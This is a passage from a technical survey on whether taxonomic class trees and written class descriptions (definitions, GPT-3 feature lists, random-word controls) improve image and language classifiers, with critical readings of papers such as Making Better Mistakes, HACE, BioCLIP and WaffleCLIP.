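Milder settings looked better on iNaturalist'19, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species. Soft labels with $\beta = 30$ lowered severity from 2.43 to 2.35 and left the error at 44%. But the advantage disappeared when Karthik and colleagues retrained the networks without first shrinking the photographs, which made every network more accurate. The ordinary network then reached 59.6% accuracy with an average distance of 0.96, and the soft-label network reached 58.2% with an average distance of 0.98. Soft labels now improved only the order of the lower guesses, reducing the average distance of the five best guesses from 1.84 to 1.55.

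In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto and colleagues found that networks trained with a random tree made much more severe mistakes, but they measured severity on that same random tree. The result therefore shows that it is hard to train a network to make mistakes that follow an arbitrary hierarchy. Huskies look like beagles wherever the tree places them, and a real taxonomy often matches appearance.

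The random tree sometimes led to fewer mistakes overall, and Bertinetto and colleagues suspect this is because a real hierarchy keeps the network from exploiting brittle correlations. A simpler explanation is that a real tree rewards the network for treating huskies and beagles alike, when it already has trouble separating them. A random tree might pair the husky with a truck, which the network can tell apart anyway.

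Some papers do report higher accuracy. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge*, Brust and Denzler (2018) gave every node of the tree its own yes-or-no output, which estimates the probability of that node given its parent. A picture of a husky trains the outputs for dog, vehicle, husky and beagle but not those for truck and car, because those two apply only to vehicles. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49.1% to 54.2%, but the baseline used mean squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, so it was not the strongest comparison.

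On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same method learned much faster at first but had no final advantage. Its accuracy after 500 training steps was 10.7%, against 2.8% for the baseline, but its final accuracy was 54.6%, against 55.4%. The early lead is a saving in computation. It does not show that the tree reduced the number of examples needed, because both networks were trained on the same labelled pictures.

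### Choosing the least costly answer

Karthik and colleagues propose leaving the training alone. Their method takes an ordinary network's probabilities and changes only the rule for picking an answer. Instead of the most probable class, the program picks the one with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \sum_j C_{k,j}\; p(j \mid x)$$

where $C_{k,j}$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of classes $k$ and $j$. The rule is a textbook one from the 1970s.

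In the four-class tree, suppose a network gives truck a probability of 0.40, husky 0.32, beagle 0.26 and car 0.02. Confusing two classes in the same group costs 1, and confusing classes from different groups costs 2. The expected cost is 0.02 + 2 × 0.58 = 1.18 for answering "truck" and 0.26 + 2 × 0.42 = 1.10 for answering "husky". The program outputs "husky" even though truck is the most probable class, because the picture probably shows some kind of dog.

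The rule seldom changes the top answer. Karthik and colleagues prove that, for any tree, a class with a probability above 0.5 also has the lowest expected cost. Compare the leading class $i$ with any rival $j$. If the true class lies outside the smallest branch that contains both, the two answers cost the same. Classes inside that branch, which has height $h$, add at least $h \cdot p(i)$ to the expected cost of answering $j$ and at most $h \cdot (1 - p(i))$ to that of answering $i$. Modern networks usually give their top class a probability above 0.5, so the average distance of the top answer fell only slightly and accuracy hardly changed. The ordering of the remaining guesses improved a great deal, and by more than with any of the tree-based training methods in the comparison.

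Training with the tree also worsened calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. On tieredImageNet-H, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for ordinary training, 4.0 for hierarchical cross-entropy at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 59 for soft labels at $\beta = 5$. A standard correction reduced the soft-label gap to 10.9 points. Weighing mistakes by their severity requires reliable probabilities, so the ordinary network is the better starting point for that.

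Karthik and colleagues also shuffled the classes among the leaves of the tree. Their rule still produced the best ranking, as measured on the shuffled tree. A good ranking score therefore shows only that the guesses follow the given tree, whether or not that tree makes sense.

### A hierarchy-aware loss from 2026

The idea of training with the tree returned in May 2026, with larger claims. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, introduced hierarchy-aware cross-entropy, or HACE. Its network has one output for every node of the tree, including internal nodes such as "dog". The probability of a node is its own output $\hat{q}$ plus the outputs of everything below it:

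$$q^*(i) = \hat{q}(i) + \sum_{j \text{ below } i} \hat{q}(j)$$

The target also runs up the tree. If $b_0$ is the correct class and $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_k$ are its ancestors up to the root, then

$$p^*(b_j) = d\,(1-d)^j \;\text{ for } j < k, \qquad p^*(b_k) = (1-d)^k$$

With $d = 0.5$, a picture of a husky has a target of 0.5 on husky, 0.25 on dog and 0.25 on the root. The loss is the cross-entropy between $p^*$ and $q^*$.

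Chan and colleagues distinguish HACE from hierarchical cross-entropy on the ground that it changes the target as well as the prediction. The two are closer than that suggests. The logarithm of each $q^*(b_j)$ is a sum over the choices above it, and collecting the terms gives

$$L = -\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \big(1 - (1-d)^{l+1}\big)\, \log q^*\big(b_l \mid b_{l+1}\big)$$

This is hierarchical cross-entropy with different weights. In the example, they are 0.5 for the choice of breed and 0.75 for the choice between dog and vehicle. The extra outputs for internal nodes are new. Fine distinctions also get at least a share $d$ of the full weight, however deep the tree.

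Chan and colleagues trained six kinds of network from random weights on three datasets: CIFAR-100, FGVC Aircraft (about 100 aircraft models) and NABirds (555 categories of North American birds). HACE beat ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and its average gain across all 18 was 4.66 points.

All three cases where HACE did worse used the same network, ResNet-34, which suggests a weakness in the comparison. With ordinary training on NABirds, ResNet-34 reached 71.01% but the larger ResNet-50 reached only 59.07%. A larger ResNet would normally do at least as well, so the ordinary ResNet-50 runs probably went badly. HACE scored 8.8 points higher than ordinary training on ResNet-50 and 1.6 points lower on ResNet-34. The aircraft results follow the same pattern, with gains of about 10.7 points on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and a small drop on ResNet-34.

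The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent. On aircraft, ordinary training of ResNet-34 at four learning rates gave 78.3%, 72.0%, 5.0% and 2.1%. Chan and colleagues report the best of six runs for HACE but the best of four for ordinary training, which favors HACE.

### The same gain without a hierarchy

Uniform label smoothing is a natural test for any method of this kind. It takes a small share of the target, here 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. This discourages overconfidence and contains no knowledge about which birds are related. Chan and colleagues included it in their NABirds experiments:

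| Network | Ordinary training | Uniform smoothing | HACE | HACE and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.94% | 66.57% | 67.93% | 70.81% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.01% | 72.15% | 69.44% | 73.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.07% | 71.47% | 67.90% | 73.15% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30.35% | 40.33% | 50.74% | 59.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.44% | 23.14% | 29.16% | 17.53% |
| Swin-T | 41.51% | 47.27% | 44.01% | 47.10% |

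On ResNet-50, the full method gains 14.1 points over ordinary training, and uniform smoothing alone accounts for 12.4 of them. Smoothing beats HACE on three of the six networks. Chan and colleagues write that smoothing alone does not explain the gains, which is true of ConvNeXt, where HACE leads by more than ten points. But ConvNeXt clearly trained poorly in these experiments, since both versions of soft labels and both versions of hierarchical cross-entropy left it at 1% or less.

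The 1.7 points that HACE adds to smoothing on ResNet-50 may not come from facts about birds, because HACE also adds 456 outputs to the network and changes the size of the gradients. A shuffled tree would make the same two changes, but none of the eight methods in the comparison uses one.

Chan and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. HACE raised accuracy from 96.62% to 96.90% on CIFAR-100, from 83.50% to 84.96% on NABirds and from 53.91% to 58.97% on aircraft. These results at first seem to be cleaner evidence for HACE, because uniform smoothing did not help here and so cannot explain the gains.

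The learning rate could explain HACE's advantage over ordinary training. Because HACE puts only a share $d$ of the target on the correct class, Chan and colleagues compensated by dividing its learning rate by $d$. The best HACE result on aircraft therefore used five times the base rate. Ordinary training was never run above the base rate, and its accuracy was still rising there, with 36.3%, 46.1%, 50.4% and 53.9% at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 times the base rate. At the base rate, HACE reached at most 52.7%, slightly less than ordinary training. The pattern is the same on NABirds. An ordinary run at two or five times the base rate would show whether the tree contributed anything.

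The choice of loss matters much less than the choice of features. The best network trained from scratch on NABirds, which used both the tree and smoothing, scored 73.15%, while a single layer on frozen DINOv2 features, without the tree, scored 83.50%.

### Coarse labels where fine ones are missing

So far every picture has had its full label, and the tree has only added information about how the labels relate. A tree can do more when many pictures lack a species label. Most people can recognise a gull, but few can say which gull, so family labels are easier to collect. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Label Hierarchy Transition*, designed a network for this situation. An ordinary classifier predicts the species, and a small second network predicts a matrix $T$ for each picture that converts species probabilities into family probabilities:

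$$p_{\text{family}} = T\, p_{\text{species}}$$

If a picture is labelled only "gull family", the loss on $p_{\text{family}}$ still trains the species outputs by raising the probability of the species that $T$ connects to that family.

Wang and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They hid the species labels of part of the CUB training set and kept the family and order labels. CUB has about 30 training pictures per species, so hiding 90% of the species labels leaves about three pictures per species with a full label.

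| Species labels hidden | Wang and colleagues | Range of six rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 85.9–86.7% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 79.2–82.8% |
| 70% | 82.4% | 70.9–78.6% |
| 90% | 68.8% | 49.4–63.8% |

The methods differ by about one point with complete labels, but by nearly twenty with three labelled pictures per species. In the latter case, a method that enforces the hierarchy as a hard rule is near the bottom, at 49.6%. All the methods in the table use the coarse labels, and Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on the fully labelled 10% alone, so the results don't show how many species labels the coarse ones replaced.

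Wang and colleagues' test on aircraft suggests why a fixed tree is a poor guide. The hierarchy groups aircraft by manufacturer, but aircraft from the same maker need not look alike. Accuracy fell when they replaced the learned matrix with the fixed one from the tree. After they scrambled 40% of the family assignments, the learned matrix was 5.1 points ahead of the fixed one.

### Trees in feature space

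A tree can also shape a network's features directly. The goal is to place pictures of related species near one another, so that a search with a photo of a red-winged blackbird returns other red-winged blackbirds first, then grackles, and gulls much later.

Many researchers use hyperbolic space for this. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level, but the circumference of a circle on a flat sheet grows only in proportion to its radius, so the outer branches run out of room. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows exponentially, as the tree does. A common version, the Poincaré ball, puts every point inside a ball of radius 1 and measures distance as

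$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Distances grow without limit towards the edge, so general classes can be placed near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is plenty of space between them.

Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, tested whether the geometry matters. (This is not the Shi of the semantic computing network.) A small trainable network turned frozen DINOv2 features into 32 numbers, in either flat or hyperbolic space. Shi also compared two training methods. Distance regression gives each pair of pictures a target distance: 0.2 for the same species, 0.5 for the same genus, 0.8 for the same family and 1 otherwise. Taxonomy-based contrastive training instead asks that relatives be closer than other pictures. For each level $\ell$ of the tree, its loss is

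$$L_\ell = -\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P_\ell(i)} \log \frac{e^{-d(i,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{-d(i,a)/\tau}}$$

where $P_\ell(i)$ contains the pictures that share a group with picture $i$ at that level and at no finer one, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to distance. The total is the average over the levels.

The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if all the relevant pictures come first in the search results. Shi left out matches at finer levels, so finding the same species does not count as finding the same genus. Shi then averaged the scores for the two upper levels of the tree. The NABirds test used species and groups absent from training.

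| | CUB | NABirds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat space, distance regression | 0.531 | 0.341 |
| Hyperbolic space, distance regression | 0.542 | 0.343 |
| Flat space, contrastive training | 0.580 | 0.388 |
| Hyperbolic space, contrastive training | 0.583 | 0.387 |

Contrastive training improved scores by 0.04 or 0.05, and hyperbolic space by at most 0.01. In a separate test on NABirds, an almost flat space did slightly better than a curved one, and stronger curvature made the scores worse. When combined with contrastive training, hyperbolic space mainly improved retrieval at the coarsest level and worsened it for species.

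The content of the tree, by contrast, mattered a great deal. Shi compared the real NABirds tree with a shuffled one whose groups had the same sizes:

| Training labels | Same species | Same parent group | Same supergroup | Mean of the two group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 0.672 | 0.190 | 0.423 | 0.307 |
| Real tree | 0.546 | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.390 |
| Shuffled tree | 0.587 | 0.156 | 0.288 | 0.222 |

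The real tree improves the mean group score by 0.083 over species labels alone. A shuffled tree lowers the score by 0.085, a loss due to the tree's form, so the content of the real tree accounts for a gain of 0.168. No other experiment on class trees described here separates the effects of content and form so clearly. But this one used a single shuffle, and the training lengths differed between the rows.

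The improvement came with a drop in the species score, from 0.672 to 0.546. The shuffled tree lowered that score less, to 0.587, perhaps for the same reason that random trees sometimes gave a lower error in *Making Better Mistakes*. Pulling a blackbird's features towards a grackle's makes the two birds harder to tell apart, but a network can pull them towards a random bird's and still distinguish the two.

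It is less certain how far the learned arrangement extends to new groups. On NABirds, retrieval within parent groups improved even though those groups were new. Shi tested CUB genera that were absent from training, although the training set had included their families. The contrastive model beat an earlier hyperbolic model by 0.063 at finding members of the same family but did no better at finding members of the same genus.

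### Taxonomic names at scale

The largest models that use a class tree do so through text. *BioCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) continued training CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, on 10.4 million pictures of 454,000 kinds of organism. A picture's caption can be the organism's full taxonomic name, such as "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Icteridae Agelaius phoeniceus" for the red-winged blackbird. The common grackle's name begins with the same five words, and a gull's with the first three of these.

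One network turns picture $i$ into a vector $v_i$ and another turns its name into a vector $z_i$. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to all other names in the same batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\langle v_i, z_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\langle v_i, z_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

CLIP also applies the same loss in the other direction, from names to pictures. The text network processes each name from left to right, so the vectors for related species build on the same beginning. The model can therefore be applied to species that were not in its training data. If it was trained on pictures of other species in the genus, the vector for a new name in that genus is already in roughly the right place.

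Stevens and colleagues measured what the names contribute. They trained on a million pictures with different kinds of label text and tested on 400 rare species that were absent from training:

| Label text | Accuracy on unseen species |
|---|---|
| Scientific name (genus and species) | 22.3% |
| Common name | 24.9% |
| Full taxonomic name | 26.6% |
| Scientific and common name | 28.0% |
| Full taxonomic and common name | 30.4% |

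Adding the higher ranks to the scientific name improved accuracy by 4.3 points, or by 2.4 if the label also had the common name. Adding the common name helped more, by 5.7 points, or by 3.8 if the label also had the higher ranks, although the common name doesn't encode the hierarchy. CLIP's original captions probably contained "blackbird" far more often than "Icteridae", which may explain the difference. Stevens and colleagues did not test higher ranks taken from the wrong species, so part of the benefit of adding ranks could come from longer labels. Increasing the training set from one million to ten million pictures helped more than either kind of name, raising the accuracy of a model trained on a mixture of all the label types from 30.9% to 38.0%.

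They also compared the text method with building the tree into the loss. After training on a million pictures, each model was tested on ten new tasks, with one or five labelled examples per class. A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy averaged 16.5% with one example and 26.2% with five. One that summed cross-entropy over every rank averaged 19.3% and 30.5%, and the text method averaged 44.7% and 63.8%. Much of the text method's lead probably comes from CLIP's pretraining rather than the tree, because the original CLIP, with no biological training, had already scored 33.6% and 51.5%, above both cross-entropy models.

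*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 214 million pictures and 952,000 taxa, with a larger network. On ten tasks where the model receives only class names, mean accuracy rose from 37.6% to 55.6%. With one labelled photograph per class, the model recognised 82.4% of NABirds pictures, compared with 55.4% for DINOv2. That is a very good result for a user with few labels, but it depends on the millions of labels that other people had already supplied.

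The features also reflect facts that are not in the labels. Darwin's finches line up by beak size, and freshwater fish separate from saltwater fish, more clearly as the training set grows. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the taxonomic labels, since related species tend to share habits and body plans. Their ablation suggests that the upper ranks play a modest role. Training on ten million pictures with scientific names alone lowered the score on FishNet, a test about fish habitats, by 1.3 points. The model also separated juveniles from adults and males from females within a species, although the taxonomic tree contains no information about those differences.

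Taxonomic names do not guarantee consistent answers, either. In *Beyond Flat Labels*, Tao, Sastry and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP on the same pictures at every taxonomic rank. It identified the species correctly 50.8% of the time but the order only 27.0% of the time, although the species determines the order. A readable answer such as "a blackbird, which is a songbird" may therefore combine two separate predictions. When Tao and colleagues restricted the model at each rank to descendants of its previous choice, its species accuracy fell to 4.8%.

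Tao and colleagues traced the problem to the contrastive loss, which treats every non-matching text as wrong. If a batch mixes ranks, the model is taught not to match a picture of a lion with "Carnivora" whenever that text belongs to a picture of a wolf. They instead compared species names only with species names and orders only with orders, and counted all pictures that share a label as matches. Average accuracy over the seven ranks rose from 48.5% to 79.0%, and species accuracy from 50.8% to 63.0%. The hyperbolic version had the same average but only 51.4% on species. It did better than the flat version on rare species and in the rank-by-rank test, so geometry has mixed effects here as well.

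### Which measures a tree improves

A tree most reliably improves the measures that it defines: the severity of the average mistake, the order of the lower guesses, and the retrieval of related species. These improvements help someone who will look through a list of suggestions, or who only needs to know that a bird is some kind of gull. They are weak evidence that the network has learned more about birds, since a rule applied after training can improve the same network's ranking, even with a shuffled tree.

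When the tree has a strong influence, measures that depend on telling closely related classes apart tend to get worse. Top-1 accuracy fell by more than five points in *Making Better Mistakes*, and species retrieval fell by 0.126 in Shi's experiment. This isn't inevitable, since Tao and colleagues improved coarse and fine answers together. But their baseline model's training had made the ranks interfere with each other, so the improvement partly came from undoing that damage.

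A class hierarchy is promising for sample efficiency when it adds information that the fine labels lack, such as the family of an unidentified bird or the genus of a species with no photographs. When every picture already has a species label, the reported accuracy gains are hard to distinguish from the effects of smoothing, learning rates and weak baselines.

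## Definitions and written descriptions of classes

BioCLIP's captions encode a class tree, but captions can also include other knowledge. Dictionaries define most everyday nouns, field guides list the features that distinguish a species, and language models can describe almost any class.

### One text per class

Like BioCLIP, the original CLIP turns a picture $x$ into a vector $v(x)$ and a text $t$ into a vector $u(t)$. To classify a picture, the user writes a text $t_c$ for each class, and the program picks the class whose text vector points in the most similar direction:

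$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \cos\big(v(x),\, u(t_c)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no labelled pictures for the task. The usual text is "a photo of a" followed by the class name, but the formula works with any text. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, use the strawberry to illustrate the alternatives:

| Kind of text | Example |
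|---|---|
| Class name | "strawberry" |
| Definition (from Wikipedia) | "a widely grown hybrid species of the genus Fragaria" |
| Visible features (from GPT-3) | "small, red fruit", "green leaves" |

A photograph can't show that a strawberry is a hybrid. Features such as its red color are visible, but they don't hold for every picture. For example, a pencil drawing of a strawberry isn't red.

### Definitions in training and testing

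*K-LITE* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a model of this kind on 13 million labelled pictures, adding a definition from WordNet or the online dictionary Wiktionary after each class name. When a picture has a caption instead of a label, the program looks up the caption's rarest noun phrase. For example, it adds "boxer, a fighter in a boxing match" to a caption about a professional boxer. If a word has several meanings, the program uses the first, which would be wrong for a caption about a boxer dog.

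The table shows zero-shot accuracy with Wiktionary definitions, on ImageNet and on average over 20 other datasets:

| Text in training | Text in testing | ImageNet | 20 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | 28.16% | 27.15% |
| Names | Names and definitions | 4.93% | 17.10% |
| Names and definitions | Names | 22.05% | 29.03% |
| Names and definitions | Names and definitions | 30.23% | 33.44% |

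Definitions helped only when the model had learned to use them. The model in the second row was trained only on short names, which made long definitions unfamiliar input. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to shared vocabulary. Only 13% of the test concepts appeared by name in the training text. Adding definitions, which explain rare names in common words, raised the overlap to 51%.

The advantage shrank once the user had a few labelled pictures. With five per class, the definitions added 0.9 points to a linear probe and 1.9 to a fully fine-tuned model, and both gains are smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary model. Shen and colleagues call their method sample-efficient, mostly referring to the number of pictures needed for pretraining. In one comparison, a model trained with definitions on 15 million pictures slightly outperformed an ordinary model trained on 28 million.

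Florence, a much larger model that had learned from 800 million pictures, also received further training with definitions. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.74% to 85.80%, but the same extra training without definitions gave 85.35%, so the definitions account for less than half a point. None of these comparisons includes mismatched definitions.

### Descriptions from a language model

Dictionaries often leave out what things look like. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, therefore asked GPT-3 which features would distinguish each class in a photo. Each feature $d$ in the resulting list $D(c)$ becomes a text such as "hen, which has a beak", and the score of a class is the average over its list:

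$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|} \sum_{d \in D(c)} \cos\big(v(x),\, u(d)\big)$$

CLIP needs no further training. In one version of CLIP, the descriptions raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet, but only from 52.0% to 52.6% on the CUB birds. Some descriptions were useless or wrong. GPT-3 described the smell of a jackfruit, and it described the Vespa scooter as a wasp, which is what "vespa" means in Italian.

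Menon and Vondrick also present the scores as explanations, so that a user can see, for example, that the model chose "tiger" because of the stripes. A user can also edit the lists. GPT-3's list for weddings included a groom in a tuxedo, and adding other traditional clothing helped the model recognise weddings from more cultures. Whether the explanations are faithful depends on how much the features contribute to the scores, since every text also contains the class name.

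### The control with random words

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing GPT-3's features with random words and characters. In their method, WaffleCLIP, a text might read "a photo of a waffle, which has jmhj". They also tried several ways of giving classes the wrong descriptions. These are the average accuracies over eight datasets:

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
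|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random set of descriptions, shared by all classes | 58.16% |
| Random descriptions, different for each class | 56.82% |
| Five times as many of these | 58.02% |
| The whole list of another class | 55.03% |

Random text matched the real descriptions with one version of CLIP, and with two others the real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. The gain from descriptions was also smaller than it first appeared, because Menon and Vondrick's baseline used only the class name. Adding "a photo of a" raises that baseline to 62.0% on ImageNet, leaving the descriptions about one point ahead.

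Averaging can explain why nonsense helps. Suppose the vector for wording $i$ of class $c$ is $\mu_c + \varepsilon_{c,i}$, where $\mu_c$ represents the class well and $\varepsilon_{c,i}$ is an error that depends on the wording. The average of $n$ wordings is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(t_{c,i}) = \mu_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_{c,i}$$

If the errors from $n$ texts are independent, averaging the texts reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. WaffleCLIP's 30 texts would cut it to less than a fifth of the error from a single text.

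Several of Roth and colleagues' results fit this account. When the program used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy over 11 datasets fell below the accuracy from using the class name alone. Adding random noise directly to the vector of the original text did not help either, as one would expect, because the noise averages out and leaves the original vector with the same error.

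The account also explains why some wrong descriptions do harm. WaffleCLIP gives every class the same random words, which shift all the scores by similar amounts and hardly change their order. Descriptions that differ between classes shift the scores unequally, and more descriptions are needed for the shifts to cancel out. A list written for another class does even more harm, because all its items shift the scores in the same wrong direction.

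The estimated contribution of content therefore depends on the control. With random words as the control, content contributes −0.01 of the 1.22-point gain. With swapped lists, content contributes 3.53 points and form contributes −2.31. CLIP clearly responds to descriptions, since false ones can mislead it, but true ones added little to the class name. Swapping the lists had almost no effect on birds, where accuracy was 52.47% with the right lists and 52.52% with the wrong ones.

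Adding one word that describes the whole dataset, such as "food" or "breed", before the class name raised accuracy more than the lists did. The average rose from 57.34% to 58.96%, although Roth and colleagues could add such a word on only five of the eight datasets. On pets, accuracy was 86.7% with "breed", 85.1% with no added word, and at most 83.7% with a wrong word, so the meaning mattered, probably because "breed" makes clear that a boxer is a dog. On satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%, but the wrong word "food" also raised it, to 47.8%.

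### Descriptions without the class name

Removing the class name makes it possible to see what the descriptions contribute by themselves. Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, replaced each name with a general word such as "bird". One of the larger versions of CLIP gave these results:

| Dataset | Name only | Name and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
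| Food | 78.7% | 85.4% | 65.0% |
| Pets | 87.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% |
| CUB birds | 62.6% | 64.0% | 19.8% |
| Cars | 72.1% | 74.3% | 12.1% |

Guessing among 200 birds would be right 0.5% of the time, so the descriptions do contain usable information. But with short features in the style of Menon and Vondrick, accuracy on birds was only 3.6%. Gare and colleagues found a similar drop on ImageNet, from 59.5% to 15.5%. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern for full encyclopedia articles. They help CLIP when the name is present, but accuracy falls sharply without it.

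These results make the explanations hard to trust. If "hen, which has a beak" scores highly, most of the score probably comes from "hen". Gare and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to explain a model's answers by such features should also report its accuracy without the class names.

Better-chosen descriptions can do more. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, kept the name in just one text per class, which prevents averaging over many versions of it. They used labelled photographs to select five descriptions that separate each class from those CLIP confuses with it, and repeated the selection with a random pool of texts:

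| Dataset | Name only | Selected from a random pool | Selected from GPT-3's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 51.69% | 52.31% | 53.80% |
| Textures | 43.09% | 44.73% | 47.23% |
| Flowers | 62.81% | 66.12% | 66.37% |

Most of the gain on birds and textures depends on real descriptions, but nearly all of the gain on flowers comes from using labels to select texts, regardless of what the texts mean.

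Ma and colleagues also report 50.1% accuracy on ImageNet with no weight on the class name, compared with 11.7% for unselected descriptions and 0.08% for random ones. But the 50.1% also depends on the names, because the method first uses them to narrow each picture down to three candidate classes, and a guess among three can be right up to a third of the time.

Selecting features helped less in Gare and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset. Without class names, choosing five features per class from GPT-3's pool raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%, and choosing from a larger pool raised it to 23.8%. Using pictures to choose features avoids some errors, such as looking for red in pencil drawings. But it requires labelled pictures, which unselected descriptions do not.

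Accuracy may also fail to reveal a difference between real and random text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names and represented each picture by its similarity to each text in a set. They compared the picture's nearest neighbours with those in DINOv2, a model trained only on images. Real descriptions preserved more of the DINOv2 neighbours than random ones did, even when the two sets gave similar accuracy. Class names alone preserved the most.

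### Newer image-text models

Part of the problem is that CLIP is bad at recognising features. Baron and colleagues asked it to choose the right colour, shape or size of a bird's parts from six options. It chose correctly about a third of the time, while GPT-4-vision, which combines a language model with image input, averaged 72% on colours and 81% on shapes. The comparison may overstate how well GPT-4-vision recognises features, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for each species. A model that recognised the bird could have recalled its features without identifying them in the image.

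More recent work gives the descriptions to models of this second kind. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, show the model a picture with five class descriptions, keep the one it chooses, and compare that with four new ones until none are left. They report better results than earlier methods on five datasets, but they also changed how the model processes images, so the text does not account for all of the gain. They also rewrote the existing descriptions, which often mentioned features missing from the pictures. Their new description of the red-winged blackbird mentions a "bright orange and yellow patch", where the old one had red shoulder patches, so the rewriting did not always bring the text closer to a field guide's description.

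Text can also replace example pictures in a prompt. In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) had a model write three identification rules for each labelled training picture. For each test picture, the program finds the most similar training pictures and gives the model either those pictures or their rules. They tested two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on seven datasets. When the program used only the most similar picture, its rules matched or beat the picture itself on all seven. With an input of about 1,500 tokens (the units in which such models process text and images), Gemma averaged 56% with pictures and about 75% with rules.

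That 19-point gap overstates the value of the rules. The budget fits only one or two pictures but five to ten rules, and each rule comes with its neighbour's label. Ten labels of similar pictures are strong evidence even if the rules are uninformative. Giving the model the labels alone, or rules from the wrong classes, would isolate the effect of the text. One comparison does hold the number of neighbours fixed, at ten. On the pets dataset, rules written for individual pictures gave 85.5% and a single description per class gave 65.7%. The method saves computation but not labels, because it needs the full labelled training set.

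### Facts attached to sentences

Language models can receive definitions in much the same way. *Dict-BERT* (2021) describes a model that looks up rare words in Wiktionary during pretraining and appends their definitions to the input. Two extra training tasks teach it to connect each definition with the sentence it was added to. The model's scores improved on a general language benchmark and eight specialised datasets.

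A program can also attach facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as triples such as "Grumpy Cat – type – cat". It finds the names in a sentence that have an entry in the graph. Then it either writes the triples after the sentence or, as in ERNIE, adds vectors representing those entries to the network's internal vectors.

Fu and colleagues found that with these methods, random facts, and even noise, worked about as well as matching facts. They suspect that a network cannot learn to use a huge graph during fine-tuning, so it treats the facts as noise, which may still help by making the training data more varied. Adding more triples per name generally narrowed the gap between the results for matching and random facts. They tested only facts added during fine-tuning, and they accept that adding knowledge in pretraining has had some success. K-LITE's results are consistent with this,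 since its definitions helped only after the model had trained with them.

Fu and colleagues' own remedy is to supply less. They replaced the triples with a short chain of general concepts, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal":

| Task | No added knowledge | Random concepts | Matching concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between entities (FewRel) | 84.89 | 83.43 | 87.34 |
| Entity types (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.09 | 75.47 |

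On FewRel, the right concepts scored 3.9 points of F1 higher than random ones, so the model evidently used their content. This makes sense, because knowing that one name is a person and another a city rules out many relations. On entity types, random concepts again produced most of the gain. ChatGPT's accuracy on a sample from a third dataset rose from 88% to 92% with matching concepts, but that test didn't try random ones.

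### Rare, new and ambiguous names

Text helps most when the name alone means little to the model. Shen and colleagues tested K-LITE on finding objects in photographs and grouped the classes by how many training pictures they had. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100:

| Classes | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Common | 14.0 | 18.6 |
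| Frequent | 23.1 | 24.8 |

Menon and Vondrick tested the extreme case, newly coined names, by searching for pictures of the game Wordle and of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal. Both became known after CLIP's training. Searching with descriptions retrieved all the pictures, while searching with the names retrieved none of those of Wordle and a tenth of those of the ship. The test covered only two classes, but averaging alone could hardly produce such a difference. *Seeing Before Naming* (2026) instead handles unfamiliar classes by having the model learn a new vector for the name and connect it with both descriptions and pictures.

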